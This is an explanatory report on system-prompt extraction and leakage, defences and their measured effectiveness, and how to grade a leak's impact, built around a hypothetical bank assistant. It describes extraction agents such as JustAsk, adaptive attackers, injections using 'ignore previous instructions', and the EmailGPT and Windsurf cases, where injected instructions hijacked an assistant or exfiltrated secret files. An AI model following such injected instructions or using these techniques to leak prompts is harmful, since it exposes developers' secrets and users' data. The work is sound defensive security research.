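The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers both prompt records and testing after changes. The government wrote this voluntary code partly as the basis for an international standard, which became ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard. Both documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and they agree on these points:

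| Practice | Status in the UK code and ETSI standard |
|---|---|
| Keep an audit log of changes to system prompts | Recommendation |
| Carry out new security tests after a major update | Recommendation |
| Address security risks when a setting changes | Requirement |
| Test the system before deployment | Requirement |
| Repeat evaluations on released models the organisation intends to use | Requirement |

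The status of prompt records is less clear than the table suggests. The specific log is only a recommendation, but elsewhere both documents require developers to keep an audit trail of how they manage prompts over the system's life. A developer who kept no record of prompt changes would struggle to meet that requirement.

Neither document defines a major update. Replacing the model probably counts, while adding a sentence about savings accounts probably doesn't. But adding that sentence could still count as a configuration change, and the bank would then have to consider its security risks.

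NIST's guidance is also voluntary. Its suggested actions include keeping a history of tests, but none mentions system prompts or a log of changes to them.

Of these organisations, ETSI comes closest to recommending an extraction test. Its guide gives an example in which a chatbot's developers check whether its replies could reveal prompt templates or system settings. The UK code, the ETSI standard and NIST's suggested actions give no minimum number of attempts or acceptable leak rate, so the bank has to choose both figures and be able to justify them.

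## How often prompts leak and what defences achieve

Since no official document gives Example Bank an acceptable leak rate, the bank might start by finding out how often other products leak. The largest measurement is Yang and colleagues' study of 1,200 commercial applications. They had no access to the original prompts, so their result depends on how they decided whether a leak was real.

### Leak rates on six platforms

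Yang and colleagues sampled 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. They selected applications by popularity, function and category so that the results would cover more than one kind of chatbot.

The researchers collected extraction messages that people in security communities had shared publicly and sent each one to every application ten times. If a developer had left contact details, they asked the developer whether the extracted text was the real prompt. Otherwise, they required replies with the same meaning in at least seven of the ten repeats. Two researchers then reviewed the logs separately, and both had to agree that the prompt had leaked.

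Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (88.7%) disclosed their prompt. This leak rate ranged from 81.0% on one platform to 93.5% on another. The researchers anonymised the platforms, so developers can't use these results to choose where to host a product.

The seven-in-ten rule misses applications that leak only occasionally. A message that extracts a prompt in 30% of attempts has only about a 1% chance of succeeding seven or more times out of ten, but an attacker needs it to succeed only once.

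The rule could also count some invented prompts as leaks. A model that made up the same plausible prompt every time would meet the rule, and reviewers who had never seen the original might believe the prompt was real. The results don't separate the leaks that developers confirmed from those that only met the rule.

Some evidence suggests that leaked prompts are often genuine. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five leaked Claude prompts with the versions Anthropic publishes, measuring what share of the five-word runs in each official prompt also appeared in the leaked text. The share was between 76% and 94% for four of the prompts, but only 38% for the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

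This check covers only part of each leaked file, because the files were on average 6.6 times as long as the official prompts. Most of the extra text concerned tools. Someone could also have copied the official wording into a leaked file. The matches make it unlikely that those four files were entirely made up, but they can't confirm the other 17,000 or so words in each.

### What the leaking applications exposed

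Yang and colleagues give the contents of the prompts as shares of the 1,064 leaking applications, not of all 1,200. The numbers in the last column are estimates from those percentages:

| What the prompt exposed | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Core task instructions | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tool inputs | 5.1% | 54 |
| Material from the knowledge base | 4.7% | 50 |
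| The developer's personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as keys | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules against jailbreaks and injections | 0.8% | 9 |

Measured across all 1,200 applications, the rate of exposed access secrets is 1.4% rather than 1.6%. This is a minimum for the share of developers who put secrets in their prompts, because nobody saw the prompts that didn't leak. The personal details included phone numbers and home addresses, which a developer would have even less reason to put in a prompt than a key.

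The researchers contacted 368 developers. Many of those who replied were surprised that users could obtain the prompt. Some, including the developer of the travel-planning application, removed personal information or cancelled keys.

The 52% of leaking applications that had an instruction against disclosure come to roughly 553. To find out how well such instructions work, one would also need to know how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had one. But even if all 136 did, the leak rate among applications with an instruction would be

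$$\frac{553}{553 + 136} \approx 80\%.$$

The instructions can therefore have protected at most about a fifth of the applications that used them.

### JustAsk and the missing originals

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, report an even higher success rate. They built JustAsk, an AI agent that tries to extract system prompts through ordinary conversation, and ran it against 41 models on OpenRouter. It chooses among 14 techniques that use a single message and 14 that take several. After each attempt, it gives every technique $s$ the score

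$$\bar{r}_s + \sqrt{2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}},$$

where $\bar{r}_s$ is the technique's success rate so far, $n_s$ is how often the agent has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of attempts. The agent uses the technique with the highest score. The second term is large for techniques it has rarely tried, which stops it from settling too early on the first one that works.

The researchers didn't have the true prompts for most of these models, so they measured how consistent each model's replies were. They used a language model to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated how similar the embeddings were between replies to the same technique and between replies to different techniques, and averaged the two results. An average of at least 0.7 counted as success, and all 41 models reached it.

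Extraction took an average of 4.8 turns for the 12 closed models, 2.4 for the 23 open-weight models, and 1.3 for the six community fine-tunes (models that outside developers had trained further).

But consistent answers may still be invented. If someone asks a model with no system prompt about its guidelines, it may reply that it is a helpful assistant that declines harmful requests. It will probably answer a reworded question in much the same way, because both answers come from the same training. The score would then be high even though there was no prompt to extract.

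Some of the 41 models may have been in this position. Developers who use a model through an API usually supply their own system prompt. A provider may add a hidden one, but an open-weight model on a rented server may receive none.

The extracted texts add to this worry. Zheng and colleagues rated 68% of them as weak, meaning they contained little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines on being helpful, harmless and honest. Another 29% were detailed descriptions, and only Grok gave actual prompt wording. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one. A company is unlikely to write a prompt that credits a competitor with its model, so those answers probably came from training.

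The 100% success rate also depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose after examining the scores. At a threshold of 0.8, extraction would have counted as successful for 73% of the models, and at 0.85 for only 46%.

The best evidence that JustAsk recovers real prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Other people had already recovered Claude Code's prompts by decompiling the software, or turning the distributed program back into readable code. JustAsk's version of the prompt for one Claude Code subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to the decompiled text, and both versions banned creating, changing or deleting files. An invented prompt would be very unlikely to match this closely, so JustAsk almost certainly recovered the substance of that prompt.

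JustAsk also scored 0.89 against Grok's published prompt and, for two coding tools, 0.872 against the source code of Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 against that of OpenAI's Codex CLI. All of these products had a system prompt, so the checks show that JustAsk can recover one, but not what it produces when there isn't one.

Jiang and colleagues ran something close to the missing control when they tested PromptKeeper. They sent extraction messages to a Llama model with no system prompt and compared its replies with real prompts from the GPT Store. The similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.91 when the model had the prompt. They used a different embedding model from JustAsk's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a similarity of 0.7 isn't enough by itself to establish a leak. JustAsk's 100% is best read as the share of models that described themselves consistently.

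### What instructions achieve

Zheng and colleagues used known prompts to test whether instructions prevent disclosure. They tried GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast with no protection, with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and with a long instruction that described known extraction techniques and how to respond to them.

The average similarity between the extracted text and the real prompt fell by 6.0% with the simple instruction, from 0.719 to 0.676. With the long instruction it fell by 18.4%, to 0.587. Claude Opus 4.5, however, leaked slightly more with the simple instruction than without it.

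These percentages measure fidelity, so they don't mean that 18.4% fewer attempts succeeded. They may also understate the benefit, because even an invented prompt has some similarity to the real one. If an invented prompt would score 0.4, for example, the long instruction removed 0.132 of the 0.319 that depended on a real leak, or about 41%.

Jawad and Brunel measured success rates instead, and found that the effect of a simple instruction varied widely between models. It reduced successful extractions from 27% of attempts to 11% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 59% to 51% on GPT-4.1-mini. A simple instruction takes up very little of the prompt, so the bank may as well include one. A long list of attack techniques would take up more space and could also leak.

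### Checking messages and replies

The bank could instead try to block extraction attempts before they reach the model, but a general prompt injection detector isn't enough. Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a leading detector, on their extraction messages, and it caught only 38.3%. It is built to detect attempts to take over the model's task, and a request to repeat earlier lines can look harmless.

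Defenders who check the model's replies don't have to guess what an attacker might ask. The simplest output filter blocks any reply that contains five consecutive words from the system prompt. Jawad and Brunel tested one with Raccoon, a 2024 collection of extraction messages. On GPT-4.1-mini, the filter cut the extraction success rate from 59% to 3%. But when the same messages also asked for the answer in another language, it cut the rate only to 48%.

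Such a filter would also block the sentence about the transfer limit unless the bank exempted it.

PromptKeeper's output check doesn't depend on matching words. As the model writes a reply of $n$ tokens, $r_1$ to $r_n$, PromptKeeper records the probability the model gave to each one. It then averages the logarithms:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(r_i \mid \text{system prompt, user's message, earlier tokens}).$$

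Before launch, the developer measures $M$ for many replies written with the system prompt and many written without it. PromptKeeper compares each new reply with these two groups. If the reply doesn't look enough like those written without the prompt, PromptKeeper replaces it with one from the dummy prompt. The developer can choose what share of leaking replies should get through, and Jiang and colleagues set this to 5%.

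In the PromptKeeper paper's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the defence reduced the similarity from 0.91 to 0.73, the same as with no system prompt. But its examples of leaking replies are ordinary answers written with the system prompt, so it may wrongly flag an answer that follows the bank's instructions closely and give the customer a generic one instead.

PromptKeeper also needs probabilities that many commercial APIs don't provide in full. Example Bank could use the method if it ran its own model, but it would have to repeat the measurements after each change to the prompt. If the application inserts a customer's details into the prompt, the prompt differs slightly in every conversation, and the bank would need many more measurements.

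### Replacing the prompt's text

Other defences remove the readable prompt. A language model turns each token into an embedding before processing it. PromptObfuscation searches for embeddings that don't correspond to readable instructions but make the model behave as if it had received the original prompt. ProxyPrompt, as Jawad and Brunel describe it, similarly replaces the prompt with a proxy that is meaningless to anyone who extracts it. SysVec instead adds numbers inside the model's middle layers, so the prompt's text doesn't appear in the input.

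Some defences never give the model the original wording of its instructions, so an attacker who persuades it to recite them can't get that wording. Users can still work out rules by trial and error.

The developer needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most closed models. Yang and colleagues measured search times of 12 to 30 minutes per prompt for SysVec and 31 to 39 minutes for PromptObfuscation on a high-end Nvidia H200 processor.

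Losing instructions is a more serious problem than that wait. Both methods learn from a limited set of example questions and answers, so a rule that rarely matters in those examples may disappear. When Yang and colleagues used PromptObfuscation on an agent with many complex rules, its answers became much less consistent with its earlier ones. For Example Bank, losing the fraud rule without noticing could be worse than leaking it.

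### Adding protection to the prompt

PSM keeps the original prompt and adds a short protective suffix to it. One model proposes five suffixes, the developer's program tests them, and the model uses the best results so far to write five more. Each suffix $S$ gets the score

$$L(S) + 100 \times \max(0,\ 0.9 - U(S)),$$

and the lowest score wins. $L$ measures leakage as roughly the largest share of the prompt that any of 50 extraction messages recovers. $U$ measures how close the assistant's ordinary answers are to model answers from GPT-4o, relative to how close they were before. If a suffix lowers $U$ to 0.88, the penalty is 2, which is more than it could gain by stopping every leak.

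Jawad and Brunel ran ten rounds of this process, then tested the suffixes with extraction messages they had not used in those rounds. On application-style prompts, PSM reduced the success rate of the Raccoon messages from 42% to 8% on GPT-5-mini, from 59% to 5% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 27% to 4% on GPT-4o-mini. The rates stayed below 10% when the messages asked for other languages.

These results are impressive for a defence that needs only an API. But the AI judge counted an extraction only if it fully preserved the prompt's meaning, so it would record no leak if an attacker obtained just the bank's fraud rule.

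The measure of usefulness can also miss errors. Average scores ranged from just under 100% to 115% of the original, but an answer can closely resemble GPT-4o's and still give the wrong transfer limit. The bank would have to check its important rules separately.

The search isn't prohibitively expensive. Ten rounds of five suffixes, each tested against 50 extraction messages, require 2,500 replies, plus replies to ordinary questions. But the bank might have to repeat the whole search whenever it changed the prompt.

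AREA, the defence that Yang and colleagues developed, tries to correct the shift in attention that they had found in successful attacks. It keeps the prompt and adds an instruction against disclosure, followed by eight trainable embeddings. Training adjusts the embeddings towards three goals:

- When the model begins its reply, it should give more attention to the protective instruction than to the user's message.
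- It should answer extraction attempts with a fixed refusal.
- Its answers to ordinary questions should stay close to those it gave without the defence.

This took about nine minutes per prompt. Leaving out the attention goal weakened protection, and random embeddings provided almost none. These results support the researchers' explanation of why simple instructions fail, although the training for fixed refusals also contributed to the protection.

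Like SysVec, AREA normally requires access to the model's internals. In a trial with three agents, however, the researchers converted the embeddings into ordinary tokens, which still reduced leakage.

### Protection against usefulness

To compare defences, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called LeakBench. It has 50 system prompts from public collections, 200 extraction messages for each model and about 100 ordinary questions for each prompt. GPT-4.1 scores leakage and the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

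| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) | Access the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 | API |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | Token probabilities |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | Model internals |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | Model internals |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | Model internals |

PromptKeeper's result differs greatly from the one its developers reported on the same model. It did reduce leakage to about 2.5 on two other models, but answer quality on those models was only 4.0 and 4.5. Yang and colleagues explain that ordinary answers to realistic prompts vary more than PromptKeeper is designed for, so it replaces too many of them. They also used different prompts and more varied attacks than PromptKeeper's developers did, so a developer shouldn't expect either result to carry over to a new product.

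AREA has the best balance of protection and usefulness in the table, but its designers also designed the benchmark. Their combined score weights the two equally, and AREA gets 0.77 compared with SysVec's 0.60. The essay company might care more about secrecy and the bank more about accurate answers, so both would do better to set a minimum for each measure, as they would with separate release gates.

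An average can also hide rare failures. An assistant that answers 99 questions well but invents a transfer limit when answering the hundredth will still have a good score.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed sets of messages. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) instead built an adaptive AI attacker for *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. The attacker sent ten messages in each round and rewrote the most successful ones for the next round.

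The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off and three secrets in its prompt. The researchers stopped each test when a reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which usually meant that it contained all three secrets:

| Defence | Messages before a reply scored 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Filters on incoming messages | About 390 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | About 490 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | About 840 |
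| A statement that the system prompt has priority | About 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | About 2,770 |
| Output filter | Never, in 15,000 messages |

After 250 messages, the defence with rules at both ends had let through only a fragment scoring 0.05, so a developer who stopped testing then would have thought the defence almost perfect.

The order of the defences in the table is less certain, because each one that broke was timed only once. The times for the instructions never to reveal secrets and the rules at both ends differed by a factor of 5.7. If two equally strong defences each failed at a random moment, a gap at least that large would appear in about 30% of comparisons.

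The output filter's perfect result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both check replies for text from the prompt. A translated rule or an encoded key would pass the filter and not be counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. Most of them also work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing and benefits if developers distrust their defences. Still, a filter that reliably blocks exact copies of a key is useful, as long as the bank doesn't mistake it for complete protection.

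Yang and colleagues also tested AREA against attackers who knew how it worked. With messages designed to defeat it, leakage stayed between 1.00 and 1.34 out of 10, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence. An attacker that revised its messages after seeing the replies did only slightly better over time.

AREA did worse in a deliberately pessimistic test, in which the researchers chose the best messages by comparing the replies with the true prompt, which a real attacker couldn't do. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning had risen to about 0.67, mostly because the model paraphrased its instructions. A paraphrase of something like the fraud rule is as useful to a fraudster as the original. Putting more weight on protection during training reduced the leakage.

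PSM's results don't include an adaptive attacker. Jawad and Brunel warn that a suffix may not resist kinds of attack missing from the search, and they leave multi-turn conversations to later work.

### How far the results apply to current models

The main LeakBench results use three models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama 2 from 2023. Yang and colleagues found a similar balance between protection and usefulness when they tried AREA on models with up to 72 billion parameters, but these were also older open-weight models. PSM's results come from small GPT models, the newest of which is GPT-5-mini.

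Deep and colleagues tested newer models, but without any added defence. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed all three secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst result. Each model acted as its own attacker, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it attacked less effectively.

The prompts in that comparison didn't tell the models to protect the secrets. In the Nevan study, the prompts told every model to do so, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never revealed the secret. Instructions may therefore work better on the newest models than they did in the 1,200 applications, although the Nevan tester mostly used single messages.

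If Example Bank uses a closed model through an API, it can't normally install AREA or SysVec, but it can combine an instruction, a PSM suffix and an output filter. Deep and colleagues found some benefit from combining defences even without the output filter. In their test, 23 of 5,000 messages caused a leak, and none of those replies contained a secret. The test covered only single messages to one model, so the bank can't assume that its own combination will do as well. It should run its own adaptive campaigns against the complete combination.

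## Assessing what a leak gives an attacker

No combination of defences is certain to prevent a leak, so Example Bank also needs a way to judge how much a leak matters. An impact assessment identifies what was disclosed, what an attacker could do with it and how serious that would be. These findings can differ greatly between two lines of the same prompt.

Suppose the bank has moved the transfer limit into its payment program but overlooked the access key, which is still in the prompt. One morning, somebody sends the bank this text from an online forum:

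> You are Example Bank's assistant. Be polite and brief and never joke about money. Customers can transfer up to £2,000 a day in this chat. Use `make_transfer` to send money. The payment system's access key is EB-EXAMPLE-4471. Refunds over £500 need a manager's approval.

The bank cancels the key immediately, as its response plan requires, and then starts the assessment.

### Which version leaked, and when

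An engineer first compares the text with every stored version of the prompt. The key is the best evidence that the leak is real, because nobody could have guessed it. Most of the rest closely paraphrases the prompt, but no stored version contains the refund rule, which the model may have invented. The engineer should also search the tool descriptions and help pages for it, since a model can mix text from these with its prompt.

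The comparison also helps to date the leak. Suppose the bank raised the limit from £1,000 to £2,000 in version 3, on 4 November, and added its fraud rule in version 4, on 20 November. The leaked text has the new limit, so it can't be older than version 3. The missing fraud rule suggests that the text came from version 3, but this is weaker evidence because someone might have extracted only part of version 4.

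The engineer then searches the assistant's logged replies for the key and for distinctive phrases from the prompt. A match would show which account obtained the text and how. The engineer should keep searching after the first match, since two people may have extracted the prompt separately. The bank should also treat the key as exposed from the day it was added to the prompt, even if that was long before 4 November, because an earlier attacker may have kept quiet about it.

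### What the text disclosed and what relied on it

The next step is to list everything in the text that an outsider didn't already know. Serpa and colleagues point out that a leaked prompt's value to an attacker is the privileged information it contains, and that the leak needn't be harmful in itself.

For each item, the bank asks what the leak lets a reader do that they couldn't do before. If it allows anything serious, some control depended on secrecy. OWASP gives the example of a prompt that forbids external links and code execution. An attacker extracts the prompt, then writes an injection that gets around those rules and runs code on the application's computers. This attack works only if the application relied on the model to enforce the rules.

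Exceptions to rules deserve particular attention. Zheng and colleagues describe an attacker who learns that a model gives detailed answers in an educational setting, and then supplies that setting. They argue that this could work but don't measure how often it would. For example, if a bank's prompt let the assistant discuss a balance with anyone who gave the right date of birth, a thief who read the prompt would know that they needed to find a customer's date of birth.

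The bank should test its controls at this point, even if it tested them before launch. One tester asks the payment program for a transfer of £2,001 from a test account. Another tries a new test key, with the same permissions as the leaked key, from a computer outside the bank to check whether the payment system would have accepted the leaked key from there.

### Whether anyone has already used it

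The bank then searches its logs for signs that someone has acted on the leak. In the payment system's log, it looks for requests that used the key from computers other than its own. In the chat logs, it looks for customers' messages and uploaded documents that contain `make_transfer`, a name customers have no ordinary reason to type. It also checks any payments to new payees that followed.

Finding no sign of misuse in the logs is reassuring only if the logs would have shown it. If the payment log records the key but not the sender's address, a thief's requests look the same as the bank's own. If the bank deletes chats after 30 days, it can't rule out an injection that happened earlier than that.

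### Giving each item a grade

Suppose the investigation produces these results:

| Item | What a reader could do with it | What the bank found | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access key | Send requests straight to the payment system | The system would have accepted it from any computer | Critical |
| Tool name | Write an injection that asks for the right tool | Customers don't have to confirm new payees | Medium |
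| Transfer limit | Very little | The payment program rejected the transfer of £2,001 | Low |
| Tone rule | Nothing | No control depends on it | None |

The incident should get the grade of its worst item, because an average would understate the severity of a leaked key. Yang and colleagues also treat access secrets as the most severe kind of information they found in leaked prompts.

Leaked items can also be more harmful together. The tool's input format might be harmless alone, but an attacker who also has the key could use both to write a valid payment request.

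These grades apply only to this bank at the time of the assessment. If the model were the only thing enforcing the transfer limit, the limit would get a high grade. If the leaked text had included the fraud rule, the bank would probably grade that rule medium or high.

The bank should also record severity separately from evidence of use. The key was critical even if nobody used it. Whether somebody did will determine what the bank has to do next, such as refunding customers or notifying a regulator.

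The tool name is the hardest item to grade. It doesn't give an attacker access to anything, but it might make a prompt injection more likely to succeed. Researchers have tried to measure how much more likely through experiments.

### Measuring adversarial utility

Li and colleagues propose a measure called adversarial utility. It is the success rate of a later attack when the attacker has the extracted prompt, minus the success rate without it:

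$$U = S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}.$$

If an injection works 30% of the time when the attacker has the extracted prompt and 20% of the time without it, the prompt's adversarial utility is 10 percentage points. The utility can be negative if a bad extraction misleads the attacker.

They measured it on GPT-4o, using the same 150 system prompts as in their extraction tests. The injection tried to make the assistant reply with a fixed sentence announcing that it had been hijacked, which is harmless but easy to check. The researchers tried it without any extracted prompt, and then with the text that each of six extraction methods had recovered:

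| Extraction method | Key terms recovered | Injection success | Adversarial utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.34% | 40.67% | 27.34 points |
| PRSA | 4.79% | 52.67% | 39.34 points |
| Direct requests | 16.53% | 54.00% | 40.67 points |
| RememberTheStart | 19.96% | 66.67% | 53.34 points |
| T-GPS | 10.38% | 70.67% | 57.34 points |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% | 63.34 points |

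ExtraHerO is the researchers' own method. With its extractions, the injection worked on 115 of the 150 prompts, compared with 20 when the attacker had no extracted text. (The paper's discussion puts the gain from the worst method at 6.67%, but its success rates give 27.34 points.)

These figures measure more than how much a leak helps an attacker, so Example Bank can't conclude from them that almost any leaked prompt is a serious security problem.

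### The change in wording

Li and colleagues used a different injection in each condition. Without an extracted prompt, they ordered the model to ignore its earlier instructions and print the sentence. With an extracted prompt, they asked the model to say the sentence to show that it had received the text that followed, and then added the extracted prompt.

The second version drops the order to ignore instructions, gives the model a reason to comply and adds a passage of text. Any of these changes could have raised the success rate, even if the attacker had learned nothing about the application.

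The results for output2prompt suggest that this happened. This method tries to reconstruct a prompt from the assistant's ordinary answers, and it recovered only about one in 300 of the application's specific key terms. Yet the injection succeeded three times as often when the attacker had this output as when the attacker had no prompt.

Some of the other "extracted prompts" weren't prompts either. In one example, an assistant for managing warehouse stock answered a direct request by offering to help if the user supplied a product code, and the researchers recorded that reply as the extracted text.

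One suggestion is that injections depend mainly on a prompt's critical constraints and can tolerate many errors elsewhere. This may explain why T-GPS did well, but it doesn't explain output2prompt's results well, because output2prompt recovered hardly any constraints.

The comparison between extraction methods is better evidence that knowledge helped, because the request stayed the same and only the inserted text changed. Success rose from 40.67% with output2prompt to 76.67% with ExtraHerO, and methods that recovered more key terms generally did better (rank correlation 0.83). With only six methods, unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

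Even this 36-point difference might not come entirely from knowledge of the system prompt. ExtraHerO produces long, orderly text that looks like a system prompt, while output2prompt's text is often vague or garbled. A model might be more likely to follow an injection that contains official-looking text, whether or not the text is accurate.

The wording of an attack can also matter a lot. *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 629 injection tests for agents, compared several phrasings of the same malicious task on GPT-4o. Presenting the task as an important note from the user worked clearly better than ordering the model to ignore previous instructions. Li and colleagues used a similar order in their condition without a prompt, so their 13.33% may be low partly because the attack was poorly worded.

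Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested such an order more directly on Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions and doesn't write text. In 510 test cases, they changed only the words around the attacker's request. Jev chose the attacker's action in 2.0% of calls with the plain request, but in none of 2,550 calls when the researchers added an order to ignore all previous instructions. Jev is very different from GPT-4o, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the result is a reason not to assume that an order like this makes an injection stronger.

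### The results for agents

Li and colleagues' agent experiment is a fairer comparison. They tested six agents that operate phones, web browsers and PCs by looking at the screen. A malicious web page displayed an instruction meant to stop the agent from completing its user's task.

The agent was instructed to finish immediately when there was no extracted prompt, and otherwise to use a particular action that another model had picked out from the extracted text as a way to end the task. The rest of the wording was almost the same.

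ExtraHerO's extractions reportedly made the attack much more successful, with an average improvement of 30.5% on agents. That improvement is probably measured against other extraction methods rather than against an attacker with no prompt, since the corresponding figure for chatbots, 6.0%, is exactly the difference between ExtraHerO and T-GPS.

A lead over the other methods is still informative because those methods recovered almost no key terms from the agents, so the actions they supplied to the attacker were probably generic or wrong. If an instruction that names a real action works better than one that names an invented action, the agents were responding to accurate information.

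ExtraHerO did less well on BrowserUse, an agent that controls a web browser. Li and colleagues found they could still use what the agent had leaked about its tools, by telling it to open a new tab on a page they had set up to trap it. A leaked tool name can therefore help with an attack that the original test didn't measure.

But a wrong name might do worse than no name at all, which would make the right one look more valuable than it is. *AgentDojo* found this effect with the names of the user and the model:

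| What the injection used | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| No names | 45.8% |
| Both correct names | 47.7% |
| Wrong name for the user | 23.2% |
| Wrong name for the model | 23.7% |

Knowing both names added only 1.9 points compared with using no names, but 24.5 points compared with guessing the user's name wrong. An attacker who doesn't know the names could therefore do nearly as well by leaving them out. Testing only right and wrong names might have made learning them seem much more useful to an attacker than it is.

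### A fairer experiment

To separate knowledge of the prompt from the new wording, researchers could keep the request the same and vary only the text they insert:

| Inserted text | What it would show |
|---|---|
| None | The effect of the new request alone |
| The prompt of an unrelated application | The effect of adding any official-looking text |
| A guess by someone who has seen only the public website | What an attacker could do without a leak |
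| The extracted prompt | What an attacker can do after a leak |
| The true prompt | The most that any extraction could give |

The inserted prompts should have similar lengths and formats. The guess matters most to an organisation, because a real attacker knows something about the product before a leak. For example, anyone can work out that a bank's assistant probably has a transfer tool and a daily limit.

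Let $S_{\text{old}}$ be the success rate of the original request with no inserted text. Let $S_{\text{guess}}$ and $S_{\text{leak}}$ be the rates for the new request with the guess and with the extracted prompt. Then

$$S_{\text{leak}} - S_{\text{old}} = (S_{\text{guess}} - S_{\text{old}}) + (S_{\text{leak}} - S_{\text{guess}}).$$

Li and colleagues measured the left side. The first bracket is what an attacker could gain without a leak, by improving the wording and guessing at the prompt. The second bracket is what the leak adds.

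Suppose the guess succeeds on 100 of the 150 prompts and the extracted text on 115. The leak would then add 10 percentage points to the success rate instead of 63. Researchers could test whether the difference was due to chance by looking only at the prompts where one text worked and the other failed. If the extracted text alone worked on 25 and the guess alone on 10, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.7% of the time if the two texts were equally effective.

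Wu and Lim used a similar control in another part of their study. Before the attacker's request, they placed either a claim that it was directly related to the surrounding document or a neutral line that only introduced more material. The claim raised the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.003 compared with the neutral line, far below the 0.02 they had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter.

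Example Bank could run the full experiment on its own assistant. It should measure whether an injection can start a transfer from a test account, rather than whether it can make the assistant repeat a sentence, which may be much easier.

### Whether newer models change the answer

GPT-4o is an old model, and current models usually resist injections that haven't been adapted to them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks and found that fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of them. Revising the injections over up to 64 attempts per task raised the success rates to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

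An attacker who can keep revising an attack may discover by trial and error much of what a leaked prompt would have revealed. The bank's experiment should therefore give attackers with and without the prompt the same number of attempts. If both eventually succeed equally often, the leak has saved the attacker time but hasn't made a new attack possible.

Success also depended heavily on the attack's goal. After revision, injections that only tried to change the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of such tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, while those that tried to change something in the application succeeded on 7.90%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. Li and colleagues' chatbot test is of the first, easier kind, so it probably overstates the danger to a tool like `make_transfer`.

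Knowing an agent's tools doesn't guarantee a good attack. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), a standard injection based on that knowledge succeeded 4.64% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 8.01% for a general one. The two injections also differ in other ways, so this doesn't mean that tool names are useless. But an attack whose wording was optimised by reinforcement learning reached 39.62%, a much larger gain than *AgentDojo* found from correct names.

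The most relevant test for Example Bank comes from *aiAuthZ* (2026), which used AgentDojo's simulated bank. Neither of two current models carried out the attacker's goal in any of 20 tests. With only 20 tests, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is still about 14%. The models did sometimes request actions the attacker wanted, and a gateway outside the model blocked seven such requests.

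The gateway blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee and reduced the share of ordinary tasks the models completed from 100% to 80%. Example Bank could avoid much of this disruption by asking customers to confirm new payees instead of blocking the payments. It could then reasonably lower the tool name's grade from medium to low.

### The EmailGPT vulnerability

Yang and colleagues cite two real incidents as evidence that leaked prompts lead to further attacks, but the people who found the vulnerabilities describe the prompt's role differently.

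The first is CVE-2024-5184, a flaw in EmailGPT, a browser extension that helps people write messages in Gmail. Alshehri (2024), in *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory*, reported that any user of the service could inject instructions and take over its logic. An attacker could then make it reveal its built-in system prompts or carry out unwanted instructions.

The attacker didn't need EmailGPT's prompt to take over the service, because the injection that exposed the prompt could also make the service follow the other instructions. Even if the developers had hidden the prompt, an attacker could still have run up their bill for the model's replies by sending endless requests, which is one of the harms Alshehri lists. The prompt may not have been secret anyway, because Alshehri links to a public repository of the product's code.

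Alshehri also counts the loss of intellectual property from the leak as a harm. An assessor should record this loss as a result of the attack, not as its cause. Alshehri contacted the developers three times, got no reply and recommended that people remove the application.

### The Windsurf vulnerabilities

The leaked prompt played a larger role in the Windsurf case. *Hijacking Windsurf*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes how a researcher began by reading the coding agent's system prompt, which was already available online, to find tools that an injection could misuse. The researcher noticed one called `read_url_content`.

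Windsurf's agent had a tool for fetching web pages and could use it without asking the user. A request for a page can carry information to whoever runs the website. A researcher hid instructions in a source code file, and when a developer asked Windsurf to analyse that file, the agent sent out the contents of another file, which held the developer's secret settings.

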